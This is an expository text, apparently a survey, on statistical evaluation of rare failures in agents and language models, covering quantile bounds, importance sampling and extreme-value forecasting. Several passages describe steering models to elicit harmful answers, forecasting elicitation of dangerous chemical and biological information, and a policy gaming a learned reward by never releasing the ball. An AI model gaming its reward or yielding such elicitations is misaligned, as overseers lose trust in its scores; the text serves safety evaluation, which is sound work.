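A 1% VaR estimated from 100 episodes has a similar problem. The estimate is the lowest return, and 63% of resamples include that episode and reproduce the estimate exactly. The other 37% give a higher value. The error bar therefore extends only upwards, although the danger is that the true VaR is lower. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because they all reuse the same 100 episodes.

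### The cost of checking many levels or many agents

Each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can grow with the number of limits. The simplest remedy is to divide δ by that number. For joint 95% limits at α = 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, each gets a δ of 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. The limit at α = 0.001 then needs 4,093 episodes instead of 2,995, still far fewer than the 1.84 million the band would need. This works only if the evaluator chooses the levels before looking at the returns.

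Comparing agents without this correction can be badly misleading. Suppose a developer trains 50 agents, each with a hazard probability of 1%, and runs each for 299 episodes. On average, between two and three agents will hit no hazards by luck, and the chance that at least one does so is 92%. If the developer picks one of these agents and reports a hazard probability below 1% with 95% confidence, the report is false. Dividing δ by 50 raises the requirement to only 688 episodes per agent, because the requirement depends on the logarithm of δ.

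A developer who retrains and retests until an agent passes makes the same error, and so does an evaluator who adds episodes until the result looks good. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) advises writing down the number of episodes and the rule for choosing start states before the first run. If the number can't be fixed in advance, the paper recommends confidence sequences, limits that remain valid however long the test continues.

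### Using the limits on robots

Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, turn the worst-of-N rule into a safety test. They derive it from scenario optimization, a method for finding solutions that satisfy a random sample of constraints. Each episode gets a robustness score instead of a return, and the score is negative if the robots fail to do what they should. A positive lower limit on the VaR of this score means at most a fraction α of episodes fail.

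In an example from Akella and colleagues, three simulated wheeled robots share a small arena. They must stay at least 15 centimetres apart for 30 seconds, and must come within 10 centimetres of their goals. Akella and colleagues chose α = 0.0275 and a one-in-a-million chance of error. The formula requires 496 episodes for this, and they ran 500. The lowest score was 0.0103, so they concluded that at most 2.75% of episodes fail.

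They then ran another 20,000 episodes, of which 0.13% scored below the limit. They also repeated the 500-episode procedure 50 times. The limit was valid every time, and in the worst repetition 1.14% of episodes fell below it. With six robots instead of three, 500 episodes were again enough, because the formula depends only on the ranking of one score, not the number of robots, joints or sensors. This makes the method practical for complicated systems, but the result applies only to start positions and goals drawn the same way as in the test.

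Akella and colleagues also tested the rule on known distributions, using the worst of 5,000 samples as the limit. All 360 limits were valid, but some were very loose. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and α = 0.01, even the closest of 30 limits was about 0.78 from the true quantile. At that α, the 39th-worst sample would have been enough for 95% confidence.

Limits on CVaR need one more piece of information. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, extend the approach to CVaR and related measures, but only if the evaluator knows a bound on the worst possible loss. Suppose that a better version of the stairwell robot completes 299 episodes with no return below 40. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of its episodes return less than 40. The lowest possible return is −250, for a fall on the 200th step, so the CVaR at α = 0.05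 is at least

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-250) + 0.04 \times 40}{0.05} = -18$$

Without a floor of −250, the unseen 1% could be arbitrarily bad, and no number of episodes would give a limit.

Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of performance instead of one quantile. Their robots learned by imitating human demonstrations, not from rewards, but the same statistics apply to any policy. They need only an upper limit on the distribution function, so they use the one-sided band, for which ε is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$. They also compute the exact ε, which is slightly smaller than this formula gives.

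In five simulated manipulation tasks, colours in the scene were changed after training, and 100 separate bands were then computed for each task, with 40 episodes per band. The bands contained the true distribution 91% to 97% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Painting a can lime green and the floor beige badly damaged performance on one task, while a blue cube did no harm on another. The bands usually showed which changes were harmful.

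With 40 episodes, however, ε is about 0.19, so the bands set no lower limit on returns in the worst 19% of episodes. They can detect a general decline in performance but not a rare accident. Vincent and colleagues recorded 38 successes in 50 trials (76%) with a physical robot that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. The 95% lower limit on the success rate is only 64%, so the true failure rate could be more than a third.

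### Hazards too rare to sample

By the 3/N rule, an evaluator needs about 300,000 episodes without a failure to bound a hazard's rate at one in 100,000. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that ordinary reinforcement-learning agents can fail this rarely. They trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and counted an episode as a failure if the humanoid's head dropped below a set height. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the median agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator who started from random poses would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the agent needed to learn the task.

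They then compared 50 versions of the agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The versions differed considerably, and later ones were not always safer, so taking the last one would have been a poor choice.

#### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues reasoned that an agent fails more often early in training, but often from the same difficult start states as it does later. They used episodes the agent had already run during training to teach a network to predict whether an episode would end in failure, given its start state, how far training had progressed and how much noise the agent had added to its actions.

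To find a failure, the evaluator draws 10,000 random start poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with fresh poses until it falls. To estimate the failure probability takes more care, because a sample full of difficult poses would exaggerate it. The evaluator corrects for this by importance sampling, the same idea as weighting episodes from another policy's log:

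1. Draw a start state $x$ from the ordinary distribution.
2. Keep it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted chance of failure, and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent from the chosen state.
4. If it fails, count the failure with weight $w(x) = Z/\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over ordinary start states.
5. Divide the total weight of the failures by the number of episodes.

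The square root gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are correct. If they are wrong, the estimate may vary a great deal, but it is still right on average as long as $f(x)$ is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

Suppose that 1% of start poses are awkward, and that the agent falls only in episodes that start from them, and in 1% of those. Its overall failure probability is then 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 random episodes contain one fall on average. If the evaluator instead starts half the episodes from awkward poses, there will be about 50 falls, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is 50 × 0.02/10,000, which is still 1 in 10,000 but is based on about 50 falls instead of one.

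Uesato and colleagues tested the method on the humanoid and on a car in a racing simulator, where failure meant hitting a wall.

| Episodes needed | Driving, random | Driving, guided | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, on average (median agent) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure probability within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

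On the humanoid, finding a failure took about six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. Of the 50 saved agents, the one chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in similar ways to the final one, but this assumption can be wrong. For example, a simpler search reran every start state that had caused a failure in training. It found no failures for one of the humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle those poses, though it still fell from others. The predictor did better because it could generalise to new poses, but it can't predict a kind of failure that no earlier agent had.

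To check their results, Uesato and colleagues ran each of the 50 agents 160,000 times to get reference failure rates. Two agents never failed, and the researchers assigned them a failure rate of 1 in 160,000, which they called conservative. By the 3/N rule, 160,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 53,000. An appendix also gives the chance of seeing no failures in $2/p$ episodes as over 50%, where $p$ is the failure probability. The correct figure is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%.

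The same weights can extend a quantile curve to lower levels when used in the weighted distribution function that Chandak and colleagues use for logged episodes. This is efficient only if the predictor identifies low returns as well as it identifies failures.

#### Later versions of the method

Importance sampling has since become common for testing robots. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies it to a policy that controls the Go2, a four-legged robot, and fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes. Random testing would take about 2,800 episodes on average to find one failure and 280,000 to find a hundred.

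The main weakness is that the guided sample may almost never include some kinds of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when the sample contains plenty of failures. In the awkward-pose example, an ordinary pose has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so a single fall from one would count as much as 99 falls from awkward poses and triple the estimate. If the evaluator had drawn ordinary poses in only 1% of episodes, their weight would be 99.

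A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of episodes from the ordinary distribution. If that share is 10%, no importance weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to calculate a high-confidence limit on a rare failure probability, rather than only an estimate.

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error one tenth of that rate, takes about 10 million random samples. They tested three models on arithmetic word problems whose names and numbers could be changed, and found that a few values caused most of the errors. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. They used the cross-entropy method, which starts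 with random inputs and repeatedly shifts the sampling towards those that caused failures. This reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 156. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

Uesato and colleagues had rejected the cross-entropy method because it learns too little from a pass-or-fail outcome when failures are rare. Both positions are reasonable because the failure rates differed. The language models that Kim and colleagues tested failed between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 attempts, which was often enough to find a pattern by testing random inputs, and Kim and colleagues left out the problems on which they saw too few failures. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid failed at least ten times less often, so their evaluator had to learn from weaker agents.

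In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) also use a weaker agent, but make it deliberately. They alter a language model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight the answers by how likely the original model was to produce them. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates match those from random sampling, and 500 answers can be enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. This approach doesn't need saved training data, but the altered model must still fail in the ways the original would.

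### Extrapolating beyond the sample

Importance sampling requires the evaluator to cause failures, which may be unacceptable outside a simulator. The alternative is to extrapolate from the worst observed results to worse ones.

Extreme value theory supplies the mathematics. It usually describes large losses, so returns change sign first. Somavaji NS and colleagues summarise its two main theorems, which hold for a wide class of distributions. The first states that the largest of many independent losses, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three types of distribution: Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. The second concerns the amount by which losses exceed a high threshold $u$. As the threshold rises, this excess approaches a generalized Pareto distribution, for which

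$$P(L - u > x \mid L > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. A negative ξ means that losses have a maximum, ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a positive ξ gives a heavy tail with occasional enormous losses. If a fraction $p_u$ of episodes exceed the threshold, solving for the loss gives

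$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

Suppose 5% of episodes exceed the threshold and σ is 10. The formula then puts the 0.1% VaR beyond the threshold by 17 points if ξ = −0.5, 39 points if ξ = 0, and 121 points if ξ = 0.5. The evaluator has to estimate ξ from the few episodes past the threshold. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that such methods use only a small part of the sample. Here, a thousand episodes may provide just 50 useful values.

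#### A forecast from the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this theory to predict how a language model's worst behaviour grows with the number of queries it receives. A single answer is either harmful or not, which gives nothing to extrapolate when every answer in the test is harmless. They therefore measured each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. They converted it to a score,

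$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Their Gumbel-tail method assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a score falls in a straight line:

$$\log P(\psi_i > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

For example, suppose the line passes through a score of −2 for the top query in 100 and −1.5 for the top query in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5, so the top query in 100,000 should score −0.5. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.06%, 1.1% and 19%. A model that looks fairly safe after 1,000 queries would then be likely, over 100,000, to meet a query that works about 19% of the time.

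Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all test sizes, the Gumbel-tail method had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

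Some of the forecasts behind these averages were very poor. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts across all sizes were within one order of magnitude. If the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. A developer can't know in advance which forecasts will be in that 28%.

#### When the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, note that the forecast assumes the tail stays straight up to the deployment size and the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If the tail is heavier than the line, the forecast is too low. Even if the tail is straight, the forecast has considerable error because the line is fitted to ten noisy points. When they applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic in users' chat logs, it underestimated the highest risk for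 all eleven language models they tested.

They also applied the method to reinforcement learning, apparently for the first time. An agent has to reach a goal in a grid, and about 0.15% of layouts contain many traps. The agent's score on a layout is its expected regret, which is how far its expected return falls short of the best possible. The forecast uses scores on 96 layouts to predict the worst score among 1,920. The smaller set has an 87% chance of containing no layout with traps, while the larger contains about three on average. Schwarzer and Niekum designed the task so that the forecast would usually be too low, because scores on layouts without traps carry little information about scores on layouts with them.

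Their remedy is to change the agent instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split the training layouts into a small set and a large one, forecast the large set's highest scores from the small set, and train the agent to reduce the error. On new layouts, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, and the worst regret fell by more than two thirds. Ordinary training for a higher return reduced the forecast error by about as much, a factor of 15. The special training had a clear advantage only after the forecasts were corrected further, when it reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training. The agent had practised on layouts with traps, so the experiment does not show that a forecast would also work for a hazard missing from training.

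Extrapolation also needs a score that worsens gradually as failure approaches. The stairwell robot's returns instead jump from 40 for a slow crossing to −60 for a fall, so the lowest returns in a test without falls are all 40 and show no trend to extrapolate. The robot's closest distance to the edge in each episode would be a better score, because near misses could reveal the risk of a fall before one happens. Even this score would not reveal the risk of a fall caused by a wheel suddenly locking if the robot had stayed well away from the edge in every earlier episode.

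## Whether a low return means a hazard

Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of a return quantile, but the quantile does not measure harm that the reward omits. Suppose people walk through the stairwell robot's room, and the designer has not added a penalty for hitting them. The robot still loses 1 point per step, earns 100 for reaching the door and loses 50 for a fall.

| Episode | Share of episodes | Return | Hazard? |
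|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 200 steps | 5% | −200 | No |
| Falls on step 10 | 1% | −60 | Yes |
| Reaches the door in 30 steps | 88% | 70 | No |
| Knocks someone over and reaches the door in 20 steps | 6% | 80 | Yes |

The return is an unreliable sign of whether a hazard occurred. The robot gets its lowest return when it stands still, which hurts nobody, and its highest when it knocks someone over, because it didn't slow down. Although the hazard probability is 7%, the episodes that produce the 5% VaR of −200 contain no hazards.

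If an engineer fixes the fault that makes the robot freeze, so that those episodes become safe 30-step crossings, the 5% VaR rises from −200 to 70, but the hazard probability stays at 7%. If the engineer instead teaches the original robot to wait for people, the collisions become 30-step crossings and the hazard probability falls to 1%. The 5% VaR stays at −200, however, and the mean return drops by 0.6 points. The original robot's return distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over that of the safer robot.

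Standing still is harmless for this robot only because of where it works. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway gets a low return and is also a hazard.

### The penalty decides where a hazard falls on the curve

The obvious repair is to subtract points for hitting someone. The size of the penalty then determines where the collisions appear.

| Penalty for hitting someone | Return of that episode | Levels of α that the collisions occupy | 5% VaR |
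|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 94% to 100% | −200 |
| 20 | 60 | 6% to 12% | −200 |
| 200 | −120 | 5% to 11% | −200 |
| 500 | −420 | 0% to 6% | −420 |

The robot behaves identically in all four rows. The 5% VaR stays at −200 for any penalty up to 280 points. Above that, the VaR depends entirely on the penalty, so doubling the penalty from 500 to 1,000 would lower the VaR to −920 without any more collisions.

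Because the return is a sum, the robot can also make up for a penalty within the same episode. With a penalty of 20, hitting someone lowers the return as much as arriving 20 steps late, so a shortcut through a crowd that saves 25 steps raises the return even if the robot hits someone. An evaluator who has stored the collisions separately can recalculate the returns with several penalties. If the ranking of two policies changes, the original ranking was due to the choice of penalty rather than the policies' behaviour.

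### Return, cost, flag or worst moment

An evaluator can also sort episodes by other numbers. The next table adds a near miss, in which the robot drives along the edge of the stairwell. Cost is the number of steps spent within 20 centimetres of a person or the edge.

| Episode | Return | Cost | Hazard flag | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | −200 | 0 | 0 | 150 cm |
| Falls on step 10 | −60 | 2 | 1 | 0 cm |
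| Reaches the door in 30 steps | 70 | 0 | 0 | 60 cm |
| Follows the edge, reaches the door in 22 steps | 78 | 9 | 0 | 15 cm |
| Knocks someone over, reaches the door in 20 steps | 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 cm |

A summed cost keeps task rewards out of the total, so a reward for finishing quickly can't offset the cost of a collision. But it can still rank episodes badly. Here, the near miss has nine times the cost of the collision, because the robot spent longer near the edge than near the person.

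The hazard flag is 1 if the episode contains a hazard and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is the hazard probability, the quantile curve of the flag $H$ has a single step:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(H) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \alpha < p \\ 0 & \text{if } \alpha \ge p \end{cases}$$

The only information in the curve is the position of its step, $p$. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey of tail measures for robots, that the probability of an event is the mean of a yes-or-no variable. CVaR adds no information, since it equals $p/\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is above $p$ and 1 otherwise. An evaluator who has only flags should therefore count them and calculate a confidence limit on the hazard probability.

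A flag also omits severity. In Tetteh and Fleming's two-hazard run, a flag for exceeding the cost budget would not show how far over budget the unsafe episodes went.

Robot verification often uses a robustness score, taken at the worst moment of the episode. Akella and colleagues suggest using the smallest distance to any obstacle, with its sign reversed so that a higher number is worse. Adding the required margin $m$ puts the limit at zero:

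$$C = m - \min_t d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the distance at step $t$. If the VaR of this cost at level α is zero or less, the robot keeps its margin in at least a fraction 1 − α of episodes. The limits from the scenario method apply to scores of this kind. A long safe stretch can't make up for one bad moment, because only the minimum counts.

Unlike a flag, the closest distance to a hazard also records near misses. In the original set of episodes, its quantile curve would be zero up to α = 0.07, the hazard probability. Just above that point, its value would be the smallest distance among the episodes that avoided the hazard.

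Taking the minimum also has drawbacks. The closest distance is zero whether the robot brushes someone's sleeve or hits five people at full speed. A sum is a better measure of harms that build up, such as radiation exposure. Distances to people or edges would also miss hazards that nobody thought to measure, such as a stationary robot blocking a fire exit.

### Value-at-Risk over reward functions

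In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers the reward function from examples of good behaviour, but many different reward functions can explain the same examples. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure the risk this ambiguity creates. They sample many plausible reward functions, calculate how far the policy's expected return falls short of the best possible under each one, and take a high quantile of the shortfalls. Their VaR at 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here.

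This is a different quantity from the VaR of an agent's returns. Let $G_R(\tau)$ be the return of episode τ under reward function $R$, and let $D$ be the examples. In terms of returns rather than shortfalls, the two are

$$\text{over episodes:}\quad \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\bigl(G_R(\tau)\bigr), \qquad \tau \sim \pi,\ R \text{ fixed}$$

$$\text{over rewards:}\quad \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[G_R(\tau)]\bigr), \qquad R \sim P(R \mid D)$$

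| | VaR over episodes | VaR over reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| Each number in the sorted list | The return of one episode | The average return under one reward function |
| Meaning of a low value | Some episodes score badly | Some plausible reward functions rate the policy badly |
| How to reduce the uncertainty | Run more episodes | Collect more examples or rankings |
| What it can miss | Harm that the reward ignores | Rare accidents, which the average hides |

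Brown and Niekum tested their measure on three policies for a simulated car on a busy highway, inferring the reward from one example of safe driving. They compared the measure with a bound based on the worst possible reward function.

| Policy | Collisions | VaR bound on shortfall | Worst-case bound on shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
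| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The VaR bound ranks the policies in order of collisions, but the worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last. The example driver changed lanes at random, so the safe policy's most visible difference from the driver was its preference for the right lane. The worst-case bound assumes that the true reward depends only on the largest difference, however implausible that is. VaR gives little weight to reward functions that the example makes unlikely.

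#### The policy that never released the ball

The 2017 method had to solve the whole task again for every sampled reward function, which is impractical for video games. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, found a faster way that uses rankings of recorded games:

1. A network learns a set of features from the screen images, and each candidate reward function is a weighted sum of these features.
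2. A sampler draws 100,000 sets of weights, favouring those that agree with the rankings.
3. The policy plays 30 games, which give the average total of each feature.
4. Multiplying these totals by each set of weights gives 100,000 expected returns, and their 0.05-quantile is the VaR.

In step 2, the probability that a reward function $R$ assigns to someone preferring game $j$ to game $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

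where $R(\tau)$ is the game's total reward and β reflects how far to trust the rankings.

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Brown and Niekum noticed that better policies played longer games, so a learned reward might add a small amount for every step. They tested this with a policy that never releases the ball and waits almost 100,000 steps until the emulator stops. Its true score was always zero, but its mean predicted return was 6,256, an average of only 0.06 per step. That total was about three times the predicted return of a policy that scored 420 points.

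The VaR over reward functions was −135, the lowest of any policy tested. A quantile curve over episodes couldn't have shown the problem, because every game was practically the same. Under the average learned reward, that curve would have been almost flat and very high.

A follow-up, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), repeated the test with better features and 200,000 reward functions. The result for Breakout was less clear. The table shows predictions based on the original 12 ranked games, then predictions after adding one game from each of the last two policies.

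| Policy | True score | Mean, before | 5% VaR, before | Mean, after | 5% VaR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, barely trained | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D, partly trained | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward function | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the extra rankings, the idle policy had a higher VaR than policy A, even though policy A scored some points, and the best policy had by far the lowest VaR. This is probably because the best example game scored only 32 points, so the rankings contained no evidence about breaking the upper rows of bricks. A low VaR over reward functions can therefore mean that a policy is unfamiliar rather than bad.

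Two more rankings corrected both errors, but making them required knowing that one game was better than the original 12 and the other was worse. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the measure worked without extra rankings. The idle policy had the highest mean prediction, 102.5, but a VaR of −1,557.

Of four human demonstrations in the racing game Enduro, the one in which the player deliberately rammed other cars had the lowest VaR. The mean prediction gave the same order for all four, so VaR added nothing in this case.

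The method can only consider reward functions built from its learned features. If no feature responds to a hazard, none of the 200,000 reward functions can penalise it, so the VaR will not show it. The 2020 paper states that its bounds assume good features and accurate rankings, and leaves detecting missing features to future work. In some of the other games tested in 2019, the sampled reward functions were less useful for ranking policies, possibly because the features fitted the 12 example games too closely.

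### Plots that rank prompts instead of results

Quantile plots are also used in language-model training, where an episode is a prompt and the model's response, and a learned scorer gives the reward at the end. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) plots the average reward of the responses against quantiles of the prompts, not of the returns. The most negative or toxic prompts are on the left.

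Their training method does rank results. It starts with whole batches of responses, so the model can learn from good ones, then gradually discards the high-scoring ones until only the worst fraction α remains. This approximates training on CVaR. They compared it with ordinary training on the mean reward (RLHF), using GPT-2, a small language model. The table gives average scores for the worst prompts in two tasks. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

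| Model | Film reviews, positive sentiment | Online comments, lack of toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | −2.61 | 0.35 |
| RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 |

Risk-averse training helped most on the hardest prompts. A plot that ranks prompts is a good way to see this, and it can also show which kinds of input still cause problems.

The curve can't show rare bad responses, because every point is an average. Suppose that on the hardest tenth of prompts, one model always scores 0, while another scores +1 nine times out of ten and −9 the tenth time. Both average 0, so they share the same point on the plot. If a harmless prompt occasionally leads to a toxic response, that response slightly lowers the right-hand side of the curve instead of appearing in the left tail. Unlike a curve of VaR against α, this curve can also fall as the quantile increases.

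A low return in the film-review task does not indicate a hazard, because a negative review harms nobody. One prompt calls a film awful and ends with "The acting". The risk-averse model completed the sentence with "was fantastic", which raised the score from −2.99 for the prompt alone to +0.69. The lower tail in this task contains unfavourable opinions, so improving it is evidence that the training method works, but not that the model is safer.

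### Training on the whole distribution of outputs

Later methods let a developer choose which part of the distribution to improve. In *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025), the developer specifies improvements at chosen quantiles of one or more rewards, and the method adjusts the reward to enforce them. Wang and colleagues report better results in the targeted tails on conversation and coding tasks, with no loss of overall performance.

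Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the distribution of harm. They build on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and then limits the mean harm cost. Their method, RAD, compares the new model's cost quantiles with those of a reference model and requires that

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\bigl(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\bigr)_+ \, dq \ge \kappa$$

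Here $Q(q)$ is the $q$-quantile of the cost, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. The weights $w(q)$ set how much each quantile counts. Equal weights cover the whole curve, weighting only the highest costs corresponds to CVaR, and weighting a single quantile corresponds to VaR.

Because negative differences count as zero, a deterioration at some quantiles does not offset improvements at others. Suppose all quantiles have equal weight, and a new model lowers the cost by 20 at the best 90% of quantiles but raises it by 1,000 at the worst 10%. The integral is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which satisfies the requirement of κ = 10 used in the experiments. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a large integral does not by itself prove dominance, but they expect such deteriorations to shrink towards zero as training converges.

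The experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters, trained with three random seeds. The learned cost model scored responses to ordinary test prompts, and the language model GPT-4o-mini compared responses to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

| Constraint during training | Safe responses, according to the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
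|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost (Safe RLHF) | 93% | – | – |
| All quantiles equally | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One quantile (VaR) | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Highest quantiles (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Weights rising exponentially with cost | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The VaR version had the fewest safe responses and varied most between seeds, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. This is plausible because the constraint applies to only one point on the quantile curve. On HarmBench, however, it beat Safe RLHF more often than it lost, by a margin that is small relative to the variation between seeds. The cost model's results also warrant some caution because it supplied the costs during training.

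Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, make α a setting the user can change after training. A small network converts the chosen α into a mixture of several sets of parameters. They trained one model at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at levels in between. On a safety task at α = 0.2, its CVaR score was 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained for that level and 5.57 for one trained for α = 0.9. These results are for a model with only 70 million parameters.

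Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. If one prompt in a hundred always leads to harmful responses, a 1% CVaR over all responses together would be calculated entirely from those responses. Their measure gives that prompt the same weight as each of the other 99.

Liu and colleagues also asked another language model to judge the responses. At α = 0.2, it chose the specially trained model's responses 56% of the time, a clearer difference than in the CVaR scores. They list the reliance on learned scores as a limitation, since a model can learn to raise its scores without becoming safer.

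### Calibrating a score against human judgement

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from the assumption that the automatic score may be wrong. They point out that a machine's toxicity score may not even rise when people's ratings do, in which case sorting by the machine's score puts the wrong responses in the tail. They treat the human rating as the true measure of harm and use the machine's score only as a filter:

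1. For each of a sample of prompts, generate several responses and have people rate them all.
2. For each possible cutoff, keep the responses with a machine score below it and record the worst human rating among them. If no response remains, record zero.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the VaR or CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts.
4. Choose the highest cutoff for which this limit, and the limit at every lower cutoff, stays within the target.

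In use, the model generates several responses and gives one that passes the filter. If none passes, it declines to answer. The filter needs human labour only during calibration, when people rate responses.

If there are enough calibration prompts and new prompts come from the same population, the risk stays within the target at the chosen confidence level, even when the machine scores toxicity poorly. But poor scoring makes the model less useful. If the machine gives low toxicity scores to some responses that people find very harmful, only a very strict cutoff will exclude them, and the model will also refuse many requests it could have answered safely.

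## From a good curve to a claim that the agent is safe

Suppose an evaluator runs an improved stairwell robot for 10,000 episodes and gets a quantile curve with no falls at its low end. The owner wants to know whether a fleet of these robots will avoid falls during a year in a real building. The step from the curve to that claim needs six premises:

1. The score tracks the hazard.
2. The evaluator ran enough episodes.
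3. The test episodes resemble those of use.
4. The lowest level on the curve matches the frequency of falls the owner can tolerate.
5. The risk per episode settles the risk over the whole deployment.
6. The robot behaves in use as it did in the test.

If all six premises hold, falls during use will stay within what the owner tolerates. The first premise fails if the reward leaves out the hazard. The second fails if the hazard is too rare to sample, though guided search and extrapolation can help with this. The other four can fail even with a perfect score and unlimited test episodes.

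### One curve for one set of conditions

A return quantile depends on both the policy and the conditions in which it is tested. Suppose the floor is wet in 2% of test episodes, and the robot falls in half of those but never on a dry floor. The return is −60 for a fall and 70 for a safe crossing. The robot then moves to a building where the floor is wet in 12% of episodes.

| | Test building | New building |
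|---|---|---|
| Episodes on a wet floor | 2% | 12% |
| Hazard probability | 1% | 6% |
| Median return | 70 | 70 |
| Mean return | 68.7 | 62.2 |
| VaR of return, α = 0.05 | 70 | −60 |

The robot is the same in both buildings. A rare condition became more common, which moved the tail and left the median alone.

An evaluator who labelled each test episode as wet or dry could have predicted this without running any more. If $q_c$ is the share of condition $c$ in use and $F_c$ is the distribution function of the test episodes in that condition, then

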